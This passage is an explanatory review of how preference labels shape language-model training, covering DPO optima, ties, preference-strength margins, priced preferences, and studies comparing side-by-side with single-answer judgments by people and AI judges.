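With β = 0.5, the formatting gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds of a tidy answer by about 81. A model that started with one tidy answer for every ten plain ones would end up giving about eight tidy answers for every plain one. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes this factor as (*p* / (1 − *p*)) raised to the power 1/β. Judges prefer the tidier answer by 9 to 1 and 1/β is 2, so the factor is 9², or 81.

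A model that started with even odds would give the plain answer only about 1.2% of the time, although judges preferred it 10% of the time. So even when the answers differ only in formatting, the size of the gap affects how often the model gives each one, though not which one it favours. Giving the plain answer so rarely is a small loss if the 10% were careless, but a larger one if they represent users who prefer plain text.

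For the tidy wrong answer and the plain correct one, the odds change by a factor of (9/4)², or about 5. With β = 0.1, a value that Whitfill and Slocum use, the factor is about 3,300. The trained model would then almost always produce the answer that a predicted 69% of judges prefer, rather than the other.

These factors describe the optimum, which real training won't reach exactly. They also apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, because DPO has the same optimum in theory.

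### Dropping ties

Judges often can't say which of two answers is better, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties. Some interfaces offer a tie button, while others force a choice, for example by using a scale with an even number of points and therefore no midpoint. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had to choose an answer even if they then marked it "negligibly better" or said they were unsure.

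Developers often discard close pairs before training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes filtering out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. Chen and colleagues note that for DPO, the same developers kept only pairs in which one response was rated "better" or "significantly better".

Discarding ties can make a trivial difference look important. Suppose 100 judges compare a tidy answer with a plain one, and 36 choose the tidy one, 4 choose the plain one and 60 call it a tie. Dropping the ties gives the tidy answer 90% of the remaining votes and a reward gap of 2.20, while splitting them evenly gives it 66% of the votes and a gap of 0.66. With β = 0.5, training would multiply the tidy answer's odds by 81 in the first case and by about 4 in the second.

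Some older formulas allow for ties. Chen and colleagues adapt one by Rao and Kupper from 1967, which assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two options is too small to perceive. In its simplest form, the probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − α))), where α is the threshold of perception. Seeing two answers together probably lowers this threshold, so judges may report differences that a user with one answer would never notice. If so, even an accurate count of ties would understate how often users would be equally content with either answer.

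The common practice of leaving out close pairs has a practical justification. Chen and colleagues trained models to translate and summarise, with and without these pairs. Adding them to ordinary DPO, which treats one answer in each pair as the winner, made the models perform worse. When the researchers labelled the close pairs as ties and used a formula that allowed for ties, performance didn't suffer and the models stayed closer to their starting point. The theory predicts this, because a tie should have a reward gap of zero, which leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged.

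However, automatic scores, not people, determined which pairs were ties in these experiments. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which also extends the Bradley–Terry model, lists the lack of preference data with human-labelled ties as a limitation.

### Asking how much better

A more direct remedy is to ask judges how strong their preference is. Llama 2's annotators rated the answer they chose as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta used these ratings to add a margin *m* when training the reward model, so that the loss for each pair became

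−ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − *m*)))].

With a margin of 3, the reward model incurs the same loss when the winner's reward exceeds the loser's by 3 as it would without a margin when the two rewards are equal. Training therefore pushes the two rewards further apart when the judge reported a strong preference.

Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where the answers clearly differed. The finished model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those they marked "negligibly better" or unsure, which is barely above chance. A year later, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the data grew.

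Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues object in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) that developers choose such margins by intuition. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four ratings. Other developers have treated the four ratings as probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% that the chosen answer is better, which correspond to gaps from 2.94 down to 0.62. Nothing in the judges' answers justifies these numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn from the data how large a gap corresponds to each rating, and their reward models predict the rating to within one level about 85% of the time.

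Researchers can also infer the strength of a preference without asking about it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses signals such as how quickly a judge decides, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, the method matched the performance of the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. But a judge can spot tidy formatting in a second and may need minutes to check a claim, so a quick decision may reflect an obvious difference rather than an important one. Kaufmann and colleagues recognise that task difficulty can distort response times, so they compare times only within groups of similar judgments.

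Ratings of strength could keep a tidy wrong answer from beating a correct one if judges marked tidier answers "slightly better" and correct ones "significantly better". But they wouldn't remove distinction bias, because judges would still be comparing answers side by side, in joint evaluation. The students who imagined selling a book of poems also gave ratings, and those who compared sales figures rated 80 and 160 copies much further apart than those who saw only one figure. If judges of AI answers exaggerate differences in the same way, their ratings of how much better an answer is will be exaggerated too.

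### Why order isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that without some measure of preference strength, no training method can always find the best model. Suppose two models differ only in how they answer two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better birthday poem. A developer who cares more about the medical question prefers model 1, and one who cares more about the poem prefers model 2.

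The two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their pairwise labels are identical. A training method that uses only those labels has to pick the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. More labels wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those as well. This proves the theorem that no method relying only on such labels can select the preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models.

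Whitfill and Slocum also illustrate the problem with three prompts. On one prompt, model A fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while model B is better on the other two by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, though model A is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

The theorem is about what a method can guarantee, not how often it fails. It also assumes that the developer has to make a trade-off. If one model could give both model 1's medical answer and model 2's poem, the ranking of the answers would be enough to identify it as the best. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are common. They tracked 100 prompts during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started, although the average loss fell.

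The proof assumes that labels record each preference without error. When judges sometimes disagree, their votes contain some information about the strength of the preference, which the Bradley–Terry model is meant to estimate. The theorem doesn't show that this fails, so the case against it depends on examples such as the spelling mistake and the medical advice, and on evidence about real judges.

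### Putting a price on an answer

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers and gathered more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers saw two answers and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. The stated amounts were plausible in the published examples. A labeller gave a high value of 6.34 to getting a proper explanation of data structures instead of an error message, and only 0.13 to getting a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family". Stating a price took about 6% to 10% longer than picking an answer.

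A version of DPO trained on these prices predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO, which suggests that the prices contain information that the ranking of the answers doesn't. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry model because they cluster more tightly around the middle than its curve implies. That argument is weaker because the prices came from many different pairs, while the model describes how judgments of the same pair vary and doesn't specify how the true differences between those pairs should be distributed.

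Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. The version trained on prices chose the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the version trained on prices was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%, with both methods counted as right when the labeller liked the models equally. These figures imply 12 such ties. Excluding them, the version trained on prices was right 32 times and ordinary DPO 4 times. Using the strength of preferences clearly helped when it changed the result, but it rarely changed the result in this test.

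Whitfill and Slocum then trained a small language model on all the labels. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each version favoured the response that labellers preferred.

| Cases | Ordinary DPO | DPO with prices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| All, weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| All, weighted by importance | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Better in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Better in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |

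An AI judge assessed how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. Prices barely changed the overall result but shifted the model's successes from style towards substance, as expected if ordinary labels give too much weight to consistent but minor preferences. But the improvements in substance are only 2 or 3 points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

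We can't tell from the prices whether the labellers had distinction bias, because every labeller saw both answers on the same screen. The prices were checked against the same labellers' overall choices between models, but those choices were also comparisons, so they could exaggerate the importance of the same differences.

Asking people to state their preferences as prices doesn't prevent distinction bias. The students who valued compact-disc players also stated prices, and comparing the players side by side reversed their ranking. A labeller who would pay $2 for the better of two answers might have been equally happy with either one alone.

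## The same AI outputs judged alone and in pairs

Having people judge each answer on its own can show whether labellers exaggerate the differences when they compare answers. If answers that score equally alone regularly produce a clear winner side by side, comparison may be magnifying differences that otherwise hardly matter. Researchers have tried this with people and, more often, with AI judges.

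### Ties, winners and reversals

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), an early study, used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is very weak by today's standards. The researchers picked 500 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same instruction. Thirteen MTurk workers rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs, choosing one answer or calling them equal. The researchers combined three workers' verdicts on each item and counted the higher-rated answer as the winner of its pair. They report that the two methods disagreed on roughly 60% of pairs.

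That figure counts every mismatch, including those where only one method produced a tie, and the table breaks it down. The last column, calculated from the study's totals, shows the shares we would expect if the two methods' results were unrelated but each method still produced as many ties and winners as it did.

| Rated alone | Compared | Share of pairs | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Tie | 13.3% | 12.6% |
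| Tie | Winner | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| Winner | Tie | 17.5% | 18.3% |
| Winner | Same winner | 27.3% | 20.4% |
| Winner | Other winner | 14.2% | 20.4% |

Only 14.2% of pairs reversed outright. In most of the mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other a winner.

A tie in the separate ratings was almost no guide to whether people comparing the two answers would see a difference. When people rated the answers alone, 40.8% of pairs tied, and comparison produced a winner in about two thirds of those. That fits the idea that comparison magnifies small differences, but comparison produced a winner about as often (70% of the time) in pairs with unequal ratings. The rest of the unequal pairs, 17.5% of all pairs, tied in comparison. If the raters had been detecting which answers were close in quality, pairs with equal ratings should have tied more often in comparison than other pairs, but they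 tied only slightly more often.

The procedure also affected the number of ties. On the comparison screen, the tie option included the words "Use Sparingly", which pushed people to pick one output. In the published examples, three people's ratings are averaged and rounded to a whole number, so outputs averaging 5.67 and 6.33 would tie at 6.

The raters also didn't judge each answer in complete isolation. Thirteen people produced 4,000 ratings, about 308 each, so they soon knew what a typical Alpaca answer looked like. If the researchers assigned answers at random, a rater who saw one answer in a pair would also have seen the other about 30% of the time.

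### How much is noise?

People who use the same method also disagree with one another. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives 40.6 points for full agreement and 22.5 for half-matches, a total of 63.1%. By this measure, ratings and comparisons agreed about as well as one worker's comparisons agreed with the majority verdict.

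The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the first compares one person with three and the second compares three with three, which should be less noisy. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the change of method. To find out how much, the researchers would have needed a second group to rate each answer on its own, and then to check how often the two groups' ratings produced different winners.

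People don't reliably repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but if repeated paired comparisons give the same result only about two thirds of the time, they will also disagree fairly often with the results of any other method.

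Bansal and colleagues also tried a third method, in which judges saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores are more useful than choices for studying distinction bias, because they use the same scale as the single ratings and only the presence of the other answer changes. The winners implied by these scores differed from those implied by the single ratings in 58% of 500 pairs, so the disagreements don't come only from asking people to choose instead of score. But again there is no second round of single ratings to compare with. The researchers also don't report whether the scores were further apart when judges saw both answers, which would have directly tested whether comparison exaggerates differences.

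### A riddle about an orange

Some of the disagreements look like more than noise. One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people that used the word "peeling" and followed a long list of rules about length and names. Neither answer contained a blank. The first was a dull question about who is better at peeling oranges. The second was a rambling story in which one person peels an orange and the other asks for some juice.

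Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the story, and one of them explained that it managed "to make a riddle out of it" while the other answer was boring. The people who rated the answers alone gave the dull question 4, 4 and 5 and the story 2, 1 and 2. Their explanations list the rules that the story broke. (The study's abstract describes the general pattern the other way round, with raters rewarding dense answers and comparers rewarding accuracy.)

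The rules made each answer evaluable on its own by giving raters a standard. People who saw both answers could instead judge which of the two failures was more fun to read, which was easier. They could also have counted the rules each answer broke, so comparison didn't require them to judge this way.

In another example, two of three comparers preferred one question about a battle in Sarawak, while the raters gave it 6, 7 and 5 and the other question 7, 6 and 7. That counts as a reversal, but it would disappear if two raters each changed a score by one point. Bansal and colleagues found that such narrow reversals were common. Where both methods picked a winner, the two outputs' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average if the winners matched and 1.28 if they didn't.

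### Each method passes its own test

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the choice between ratings and comparisons affects training. They took their labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, because human labels would have cost too much. One reward model learned from single ratings and another from pairwise labels. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. To measure the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003, some people compared the two models' answers side by side and others rated each answer alone.

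| Labels used for training | Gain in win rate when people compared | Gain when people rated alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise labels | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Single ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The gains are relative to Alpaca's answers without any selection. Each kind of training did better on its own kind of test, which Bansal and colleagues call evaluation inconsistency. But a win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point lead for single ratings could easily be chance. It's safer to conclude that pairwise labels had a fairly clear advantage when people compared answers, but no detectable advantage when people rated answers one at a time.

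The crossover was stronger when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the answers. In one version, when it rated answers singly, those selected by the reward model trained on ratings won 47.7% of the time, against 42.0% for those selected by the one trained on comparisons. When it compared answers, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have scored higher in the mode it was trained on because it had learned that judge's habits there.

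A developer who both trains and tests a model using comparisons would report the gain of 11.2 points. Users see one answer at a time, so their gain might be closer to 4.3 points. This assumes that single ratings reflect users' experience better than comparisons do, which this study didn't measure.

### Experts judging paintings

Some people rated the Alpaca answers and others compared them, so differences in taste could explain part of the mismatch. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, avoided that problem by having the same experts do both, though with Chinese paintings instead of AI outputs. (The paper incorrectly describes the earlier study as having used the same annotators for both tasks.) Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 works on composition, colour and three other qualities. They rated each painting from 1 to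 5 and also compared pairs, with ties allowed.

The experts agreed with one another more when they compared outputs in pairs than when they rated each one alone. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 when rankings are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. *W* was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. The difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as "artistic conception".

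Each expert gave a painting one rating per quality but compared it with about 24 others, so the comparisons contained far more information. A five-point scale also can't rank 50 paintings without many ties. Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments and report that comparisons kept their advantage. They also checked both rankings against rough tiers of high, medium and low quality that the experts had agreed on in discussion. Rankings from comparisons put paintings from the three tiers in the right order 92% of the time, and rankings from ratings did so 86% of the time.

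This is good evidence that comparison can reveal real differences as well as produce noise and invented ones. Part of its advantage is that it avoids the inconsistency of ratings, where one expert's 3 may be another's 4. But experts can agree and still misjudge how much a difference matters. If comparing two paintings made every expert exaggerate the importance of brushwork, their rankings would agree very well despite the shared error.

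Zhao and colleagues used both comparisons and individual ratings. The comparisons gave them a finer ranking, and the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on showed where good and bad lay on the scale. Comparisons alone can't show this, because a bad painting can still be preferred to a worse one.

### Clinicians judging medical answers

Ratings can also show what influenced people's choices. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed judgments from an online platform where more than 700 clinicians evaluated medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians picked the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could check whether the chosen answer had the higher scores.

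| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues add the last two columns and conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carried no positive safety signal on a given criterion. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. They therefore argue that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

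The table supports a milder conclusion, because clinicians rarely voted against their own view of which answer was safer. When the harmlessness scores differed, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). The figure for accuracy is 97%. But two competent answers will often be equally harmless, and then a clinician has to choose on other grounds, so the votes can still mislead a developer who treats every win as a win for safety.

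The same clinician compared the two answers and scored both as part of the same task, so the study doesn't test joint against separate evaluation. Elhassan and colleagues don't describe what clinicians saw on screen, but someone who has to choose between two answers can hardly score either without considering the other. Clinicians may also have adjusted their scores to fit their choice, which would make scores and choices agree more than they otherwise would.

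*Fully Open Meditron* (2026), which draws on the same platform, shows signs of such an adjustment. On average, clinicians scored the answer they chose higher on all seven criteria, with gaps ranging from 0.48 for fairness to 1.05 for relevance and completeness. For harmlessness, the clinicians' gap was 0.76, but an AI judge using the same criteria found a gap of only 0.03. Clinicians may have rated their preferred answer higher on every criterion because they preferred it overall, or they may have noticed dangers that the AI judge missed.

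Elhassan and colleagues also found that the length, clarity and completeness of answers predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, scoring 0.588 and 0.551 respectively on a measure of fit where 0 means no predictive value. The researchers call the first group surface features, but an incomplete medical answer may omit the symptom that should send a patient to hospital. The two groups also overlap heavily, since a model using every feature scored only 0.731. Testing whether comparison made clinicians care more about length would require other clinicians to score the same answers without seeing the alternatives.

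### AI judges and attractive wrong answers

AI judges make this kind of experiment easier. A language model can score an answer in a fresh session, without any other answer in its context, so its separate evaluation is freer from comparison than a person's can be. The same model can also judge answers alone and in pairs without one evaluation affecting the other.

The claim that comparison distorts AI judgments goes back to Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024). *The Comparative Trap* tested AI judges on 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other looked attractive but didn't, and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a standard set of questions with human preferences between answers. The judges either compared the two answers or scored each one alone, and the answer with the higher score counted as the winner. The table shows how often four OpenAI models agreed with the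 human verdicts.

| AI judge | Deceptive pairs, scored alone | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparing answers side by side made all four judges less accurate on the deceptive pairs and more accurate on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below chance when it compared deceptive pairs. The drop in accuracy was much smaller for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the four, so the problem may be smaller still in newer models.

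AI judges' success at comparing ordinary pairs is a little less impressive than it looks, because the human verdicts in MT-Bench were also choices between two answers. If seeing answers together makes people and AI judges overvalue the same features, an AI judge that compares answers will agree with people partly because it shares their bias.

Jeong and colleagues also examined 100 cases in which a judge compared two deceptive answers and chose wrongly. In 64 of them, the judge correctly identified a weakness of the bad answer in its written explanation. It had enough information to choose correctly but gave that information too little weight, much as the loudspeaker buyer saw that his speakers were ugly but discounted their looks.

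Another experiment isolated the effect of seeing both answers. GPT-4o mini first wrote notes on each answer without seeing the other, then used those notes to compare the two. Its accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 68% to 78%, the same as when it scored answers alone. When it wrote similar notes with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 69%. The extra analysis therefore helped substantially only when the model did it without seeing the other answer. With GPT-4o, neither procedure made much difference.

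### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured how much an irrelevant feature sways AI judgments of answers seen alone and in pairs. They showed pairs of MT-Bench answers to four open models, two small and two large, and recorded which answer each model preferred. An AI model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes.

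After the rewriting, the losing answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers, but in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and the large models were no more resistant than the small ones.

In a second experiment, the judges assessed only how well two answers followed the formatting rules in their instructions. Both answers followed every rule, so the correct verdict was a tie, but one again contained an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone. Depending on the judge, the answers tied in 85% to 93% of cases when scored alone but in only 2% to 7% when compared, although the judges could call a tie.

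Coarse scores could produce much of this difference. If a judge gives nearly every decent answer a 6 out of 7, neither a confident tone nor a real improvement will change its scores, so stable scores don't show that the judge is accurate.

Tripathi and colleagues partly address this with another version of the experiment, in which one answer followed all three rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the two answers had the same tone, both methods identified the better one well. When the researchers made the worse answer sound more confident, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while single scoring stayed about as accurate. So the single scores were fine-grained enough to reflect a broken rule, but they still changed little with tone.

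But formatting rules are unusually easy to check in a single answer, since anyone can count three paragraphs. A judge has no such standard for a poem or a piece of advice, and single scores might be steadier and less informative. Tone is also harder to dismiss as irrelevant in those cases. Some users would be happier with a more polite answer, so a judge that switches its preference to that answer may be right.

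### Winners between nearly equal answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer alone 50 times, from 1 to 10. The average difference between the scores in a pair was 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet in the comparisons the judges usually picked a winner, and on average only 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same pair.

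Yagubyan concludes that comparison amplifies quality differences that don't exist. The evidence is that neither set of answers scored reliably higher across all the tasks. But that test can miss real differences, because one model's answers may be better on some tasks and worse on others, which cancels out in the overall scores.

The scores for individual pairs suggest that some differences were real. Repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points. With 50 scores per answer, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1 points between two equally good answers. The observed gaps were roughly two and four times as large. The judges also gave almost the same verdict every time on about half the tasks, which random choices wouldn't produce. In those cases the judges were probably responding to something in the answers, though perhaps to something as trivial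 as their layout.

The study is limited because both judges and all the answers came from one company, and because the average score was about 9.3 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher.

Other studies confirm that differences between answers are often lost when AI judges give each answer a single score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 AI judges on 5,000 prompts for which GPT-4 had already preferred one answer to another. The rejected answers often scored only slightly lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in 50.1% of cases, and one weaker judge did so in 16.9%.

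A longer scale doesn't necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100, but it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. When the judge compared 7,000 pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and its choices were substantially better than those based on its scores. Many of the tied answers did differ in quality. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with answers they had made equal on purpose.

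These results are compatible. An AI judge that compares two answers can often detect a difference in quality, but if there is none, it tends to pick a winner anyway, based on whatever else differs. A developer with unlabelled pairs doesn't know which of them differ in quality.

An answer that scores lower when judged alone sometimes wins the side-by-side comparison, which *TrustJudge* (2025) calls score-comparison inconsistency. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistencies are less serious than they seem, because they occur mostly between answers of similar quality, and those pairs often matter least for ranking models correctly. That's a good reason not to dismiss a leaderboard because its judge is inconsistent, but it is less reassuring about training. Random verdicts on close pairs cancel out, but if judges consistently prefer the tidier of two nearly equal answers,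 the reward model will learn a large gap between them.

### Louder speech

Speech allows a cleaner test than text because researchers can change one property of a recording without changing the words. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six AI judges of speech quality. They copied 80 synthetic recordings, making each copy 6 decibels louder but otherwise identical.

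All five judges that could compare recordings preferred the louder copy. They chose it 57.8% of the time on average, counting ties as half, and individual judges ranged from 54.1% to 61.6%. When the judges scored each recording on its own, the extra volume had little effect: one judge scored the louder copies slightly higher, another gave them exactly the same scores as the originals, and the other three showed no reliable change.

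But human listeners who compared some of the same recordings also preferred the louder ones, by 61.2%, so the AI judges shared a preference that people have. Huo and colleagues still regard the AI judges' preference as an error, since volume isn't evidence of better speech. A user who finds a voice too quiet can turn it up, so extra volume may win comparisons but be worth nothing in use. The listeners always heard two recordings, so we don't know whether louder speech would also have pleased people who heard only one.

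In a different experiment, the AI judges did exaggerate a preference relative to the human listeners. The experiment used pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one more detailed. The AI judges preferred recordings of the detailed sentence 70.7% of the time on average, while the listeners preferred them 54.7% of the time, which could have been chance. Both groups were comparing recordings, so the difference between paired and single ratings wouldn't explain the gap.

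The study's largest contrast came from adding a second of silence to each end of a recording. A judge called UniSRM gave 86% of the padded recordings the same score as the originals when it scored them alone, but it chose the padded version in only 6.9% of comparisons. No other judge did this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reverse, scoring padded recordings about half a point higher alone but showing no preference in comparisons. So an irrelevant feature can also distort single scores more than comparisons.

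### Disagreement without a standard

Tests with AI judges can show that comparison amplifies a difference between answers. If a confident tone changes a judge's verdict when it evaluates two answers together but not when it evaluates one alone, the presence of the other answer caused the change. Developers use AI judges' verdicts as training labels, so this effect matters for training whatever the psychology behind it.

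Distinction bias also requires a mistaken forecast of satisfaction, and these experiments contain neither a forecast nor any satisfaction. The AI judge didn't ask the question and doesn't follow the advice, so it never finds out from experience that the advice was wrong. Its score for an answer judged alone is used in place of that experience, but the score is a second opinion about the answer and can be wrong too. A developer could ask an AI judge to predict a user's satisfaction, but only users' own reports could show whether the prediction was too high.

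Most people who rate answers one at a time never needed those answers either. There is some reason to trust them more than people who compare, because in Hsee and Zhang's experiments with word lists and chocolate, people who considered only one option predicted their feelings much better than people who compared. But those participants were predicting a simple experience they were about to have. Rating tax advice meant for a stranger is harder, and a rater may give 6 out of 7 to a fluent answer that would cost the stranger money.

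Like the experiment with the two neighbours, the studies of AI outputs have therefore shown only that people's separate and side-by-side judgments are inconsistent, and with human judges even that inconsistency has been hard to separate from noise. Suppose two answers tie when people rate them alone, but one wins easily when people compare them. Users may be equally happy with either, in which case comparison exaggerated the difference. Or the winner may serve them better in a way that the raters missed or that a seven-point scale was too coarse to record. Both possibilities produce the same data, so only evidence from the people who use the answers can show which is true.

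## What happens when people use the output they compared

A few researchers have watched people use AI outputs that those people or others had compared. In the most thorough of these studies, *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) built a website called Planorama to find out whether people can tell which of two AI-written plans will help them more.

### Two plans for each question

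The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. They worked on 300 questions, half maths and half trivia. Each question took several steps to answer, and GPT-4o had got it wrong without a plan. Four language models, all since overtaken, wrote two plans for each question. The plans listed the steps to take but did not include any of the answers.

Most participants saw a question with two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. Whatever they had picked, the site then showed them one of the two plans at random, one step at a time. They had 180 seconds, with a calculator for maths questions and a web search for trivia. Participants made 5,584 comparisons and used a plan 4,388 times.

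Participants were making a forecast, which could turn out to be wrong, whereas the people who compared Alpaca's answers only gave opinions. The random assignment is also valuable because it makes people who got the plan they wanted comparable with people who got the one they had rejected. The students who chose for themselves in the chocolate experiment weren't comparable in this way.

### How the researchers measured helpfulness

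Nobody could use both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after the first. A plan might therefore look helpful just because more skilled people happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the people and the difficulty of the items at the same time. An "item" here is a question together with one of its plans. The chance that a person answers correctly on the first try is

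1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the item, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. This is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a person competing against a task instead of one answer competing against another. If γ and θ are both 1, the person has a 73% chance of success when β is 0 and a 50% chance when β is 1.

The model uses time only when the answer is correct. In the model, correct answers take longer on difficult items and less time for skilled people, so a slow correct answer raises the estimate of the item's difficulty, β. The more helpful of two plans is the one with the lower β. Both plans are for the same question, so the question's own difficulty cancels out. The main result was the same when the researchers used plain averages of accuracy and time instead.

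### People couldn't pick the better plan

The table shows how often each way of choosing between two plans picked the one that helped people more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a tie counts as half correct.

| Way of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan a reward model preferred (range for six models) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
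| The plan that helped a GPT-4o agent more | 57.3% | 62.7% |

People preferred the better plan about 54% of the time overall. With 300 questions, the true figure could be between about 48% and 60%, so people may have had a slight ability to pick the better plan or none.

These figures probably understate everyone's ability, because the measure of helpfulness is noisy. On average, people used each plan only about seven times. If one plan really led to success 80% of the time and the other 70%, seven uses of each would put the better plan ahead in only about two thirds of cases. Even a perfect judge of plans would seem wrong about a third of the time.

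Balepur and colleagues also pooled results across plans, comparing the times people happened to get the plan they had picked with the times they got the other one. People were about as accurate and about as fast either way. Pooling averages out the noise in the results for single plans, so if people had known which plan would help them, they should have done better with the one they picked. The result also shows that the problem wasn't just that each participant picked what was best for them but not for others.

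Another possible explanation is that the two plans for each question were equally good, so there was no difference to predict. Balepur and colleagues reply that people did clearly better with the better plan in each pair, but they sorted the plans by how well people did with them, which would produce a gap even between identical plans. The last row of the table is better evidence. A GPT-4o agent followed the same plans with similar tools, and for trivia, the plan that helped the agent more also helped people more 62.7% of the time. That is about three standard errors above chance, so at least some of the trivia plans did differ. The evidence for maths is weaker.

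### Short plans and familiar methods

Balepur and colleagues then tried to predict people's preferences from five surface features: number of steps, words per step, overlap with the question's wording, vocabulary variety and readability. These features explained 12% of the variation in preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths plans and 5% for trivia plans.

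People liked plans with fewer steps. In trivia, shorter plans also tended to be more helpful, but in maths the number of steps made no detectable difference to helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are noisy, which would make them hard to predict from anything, so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks.

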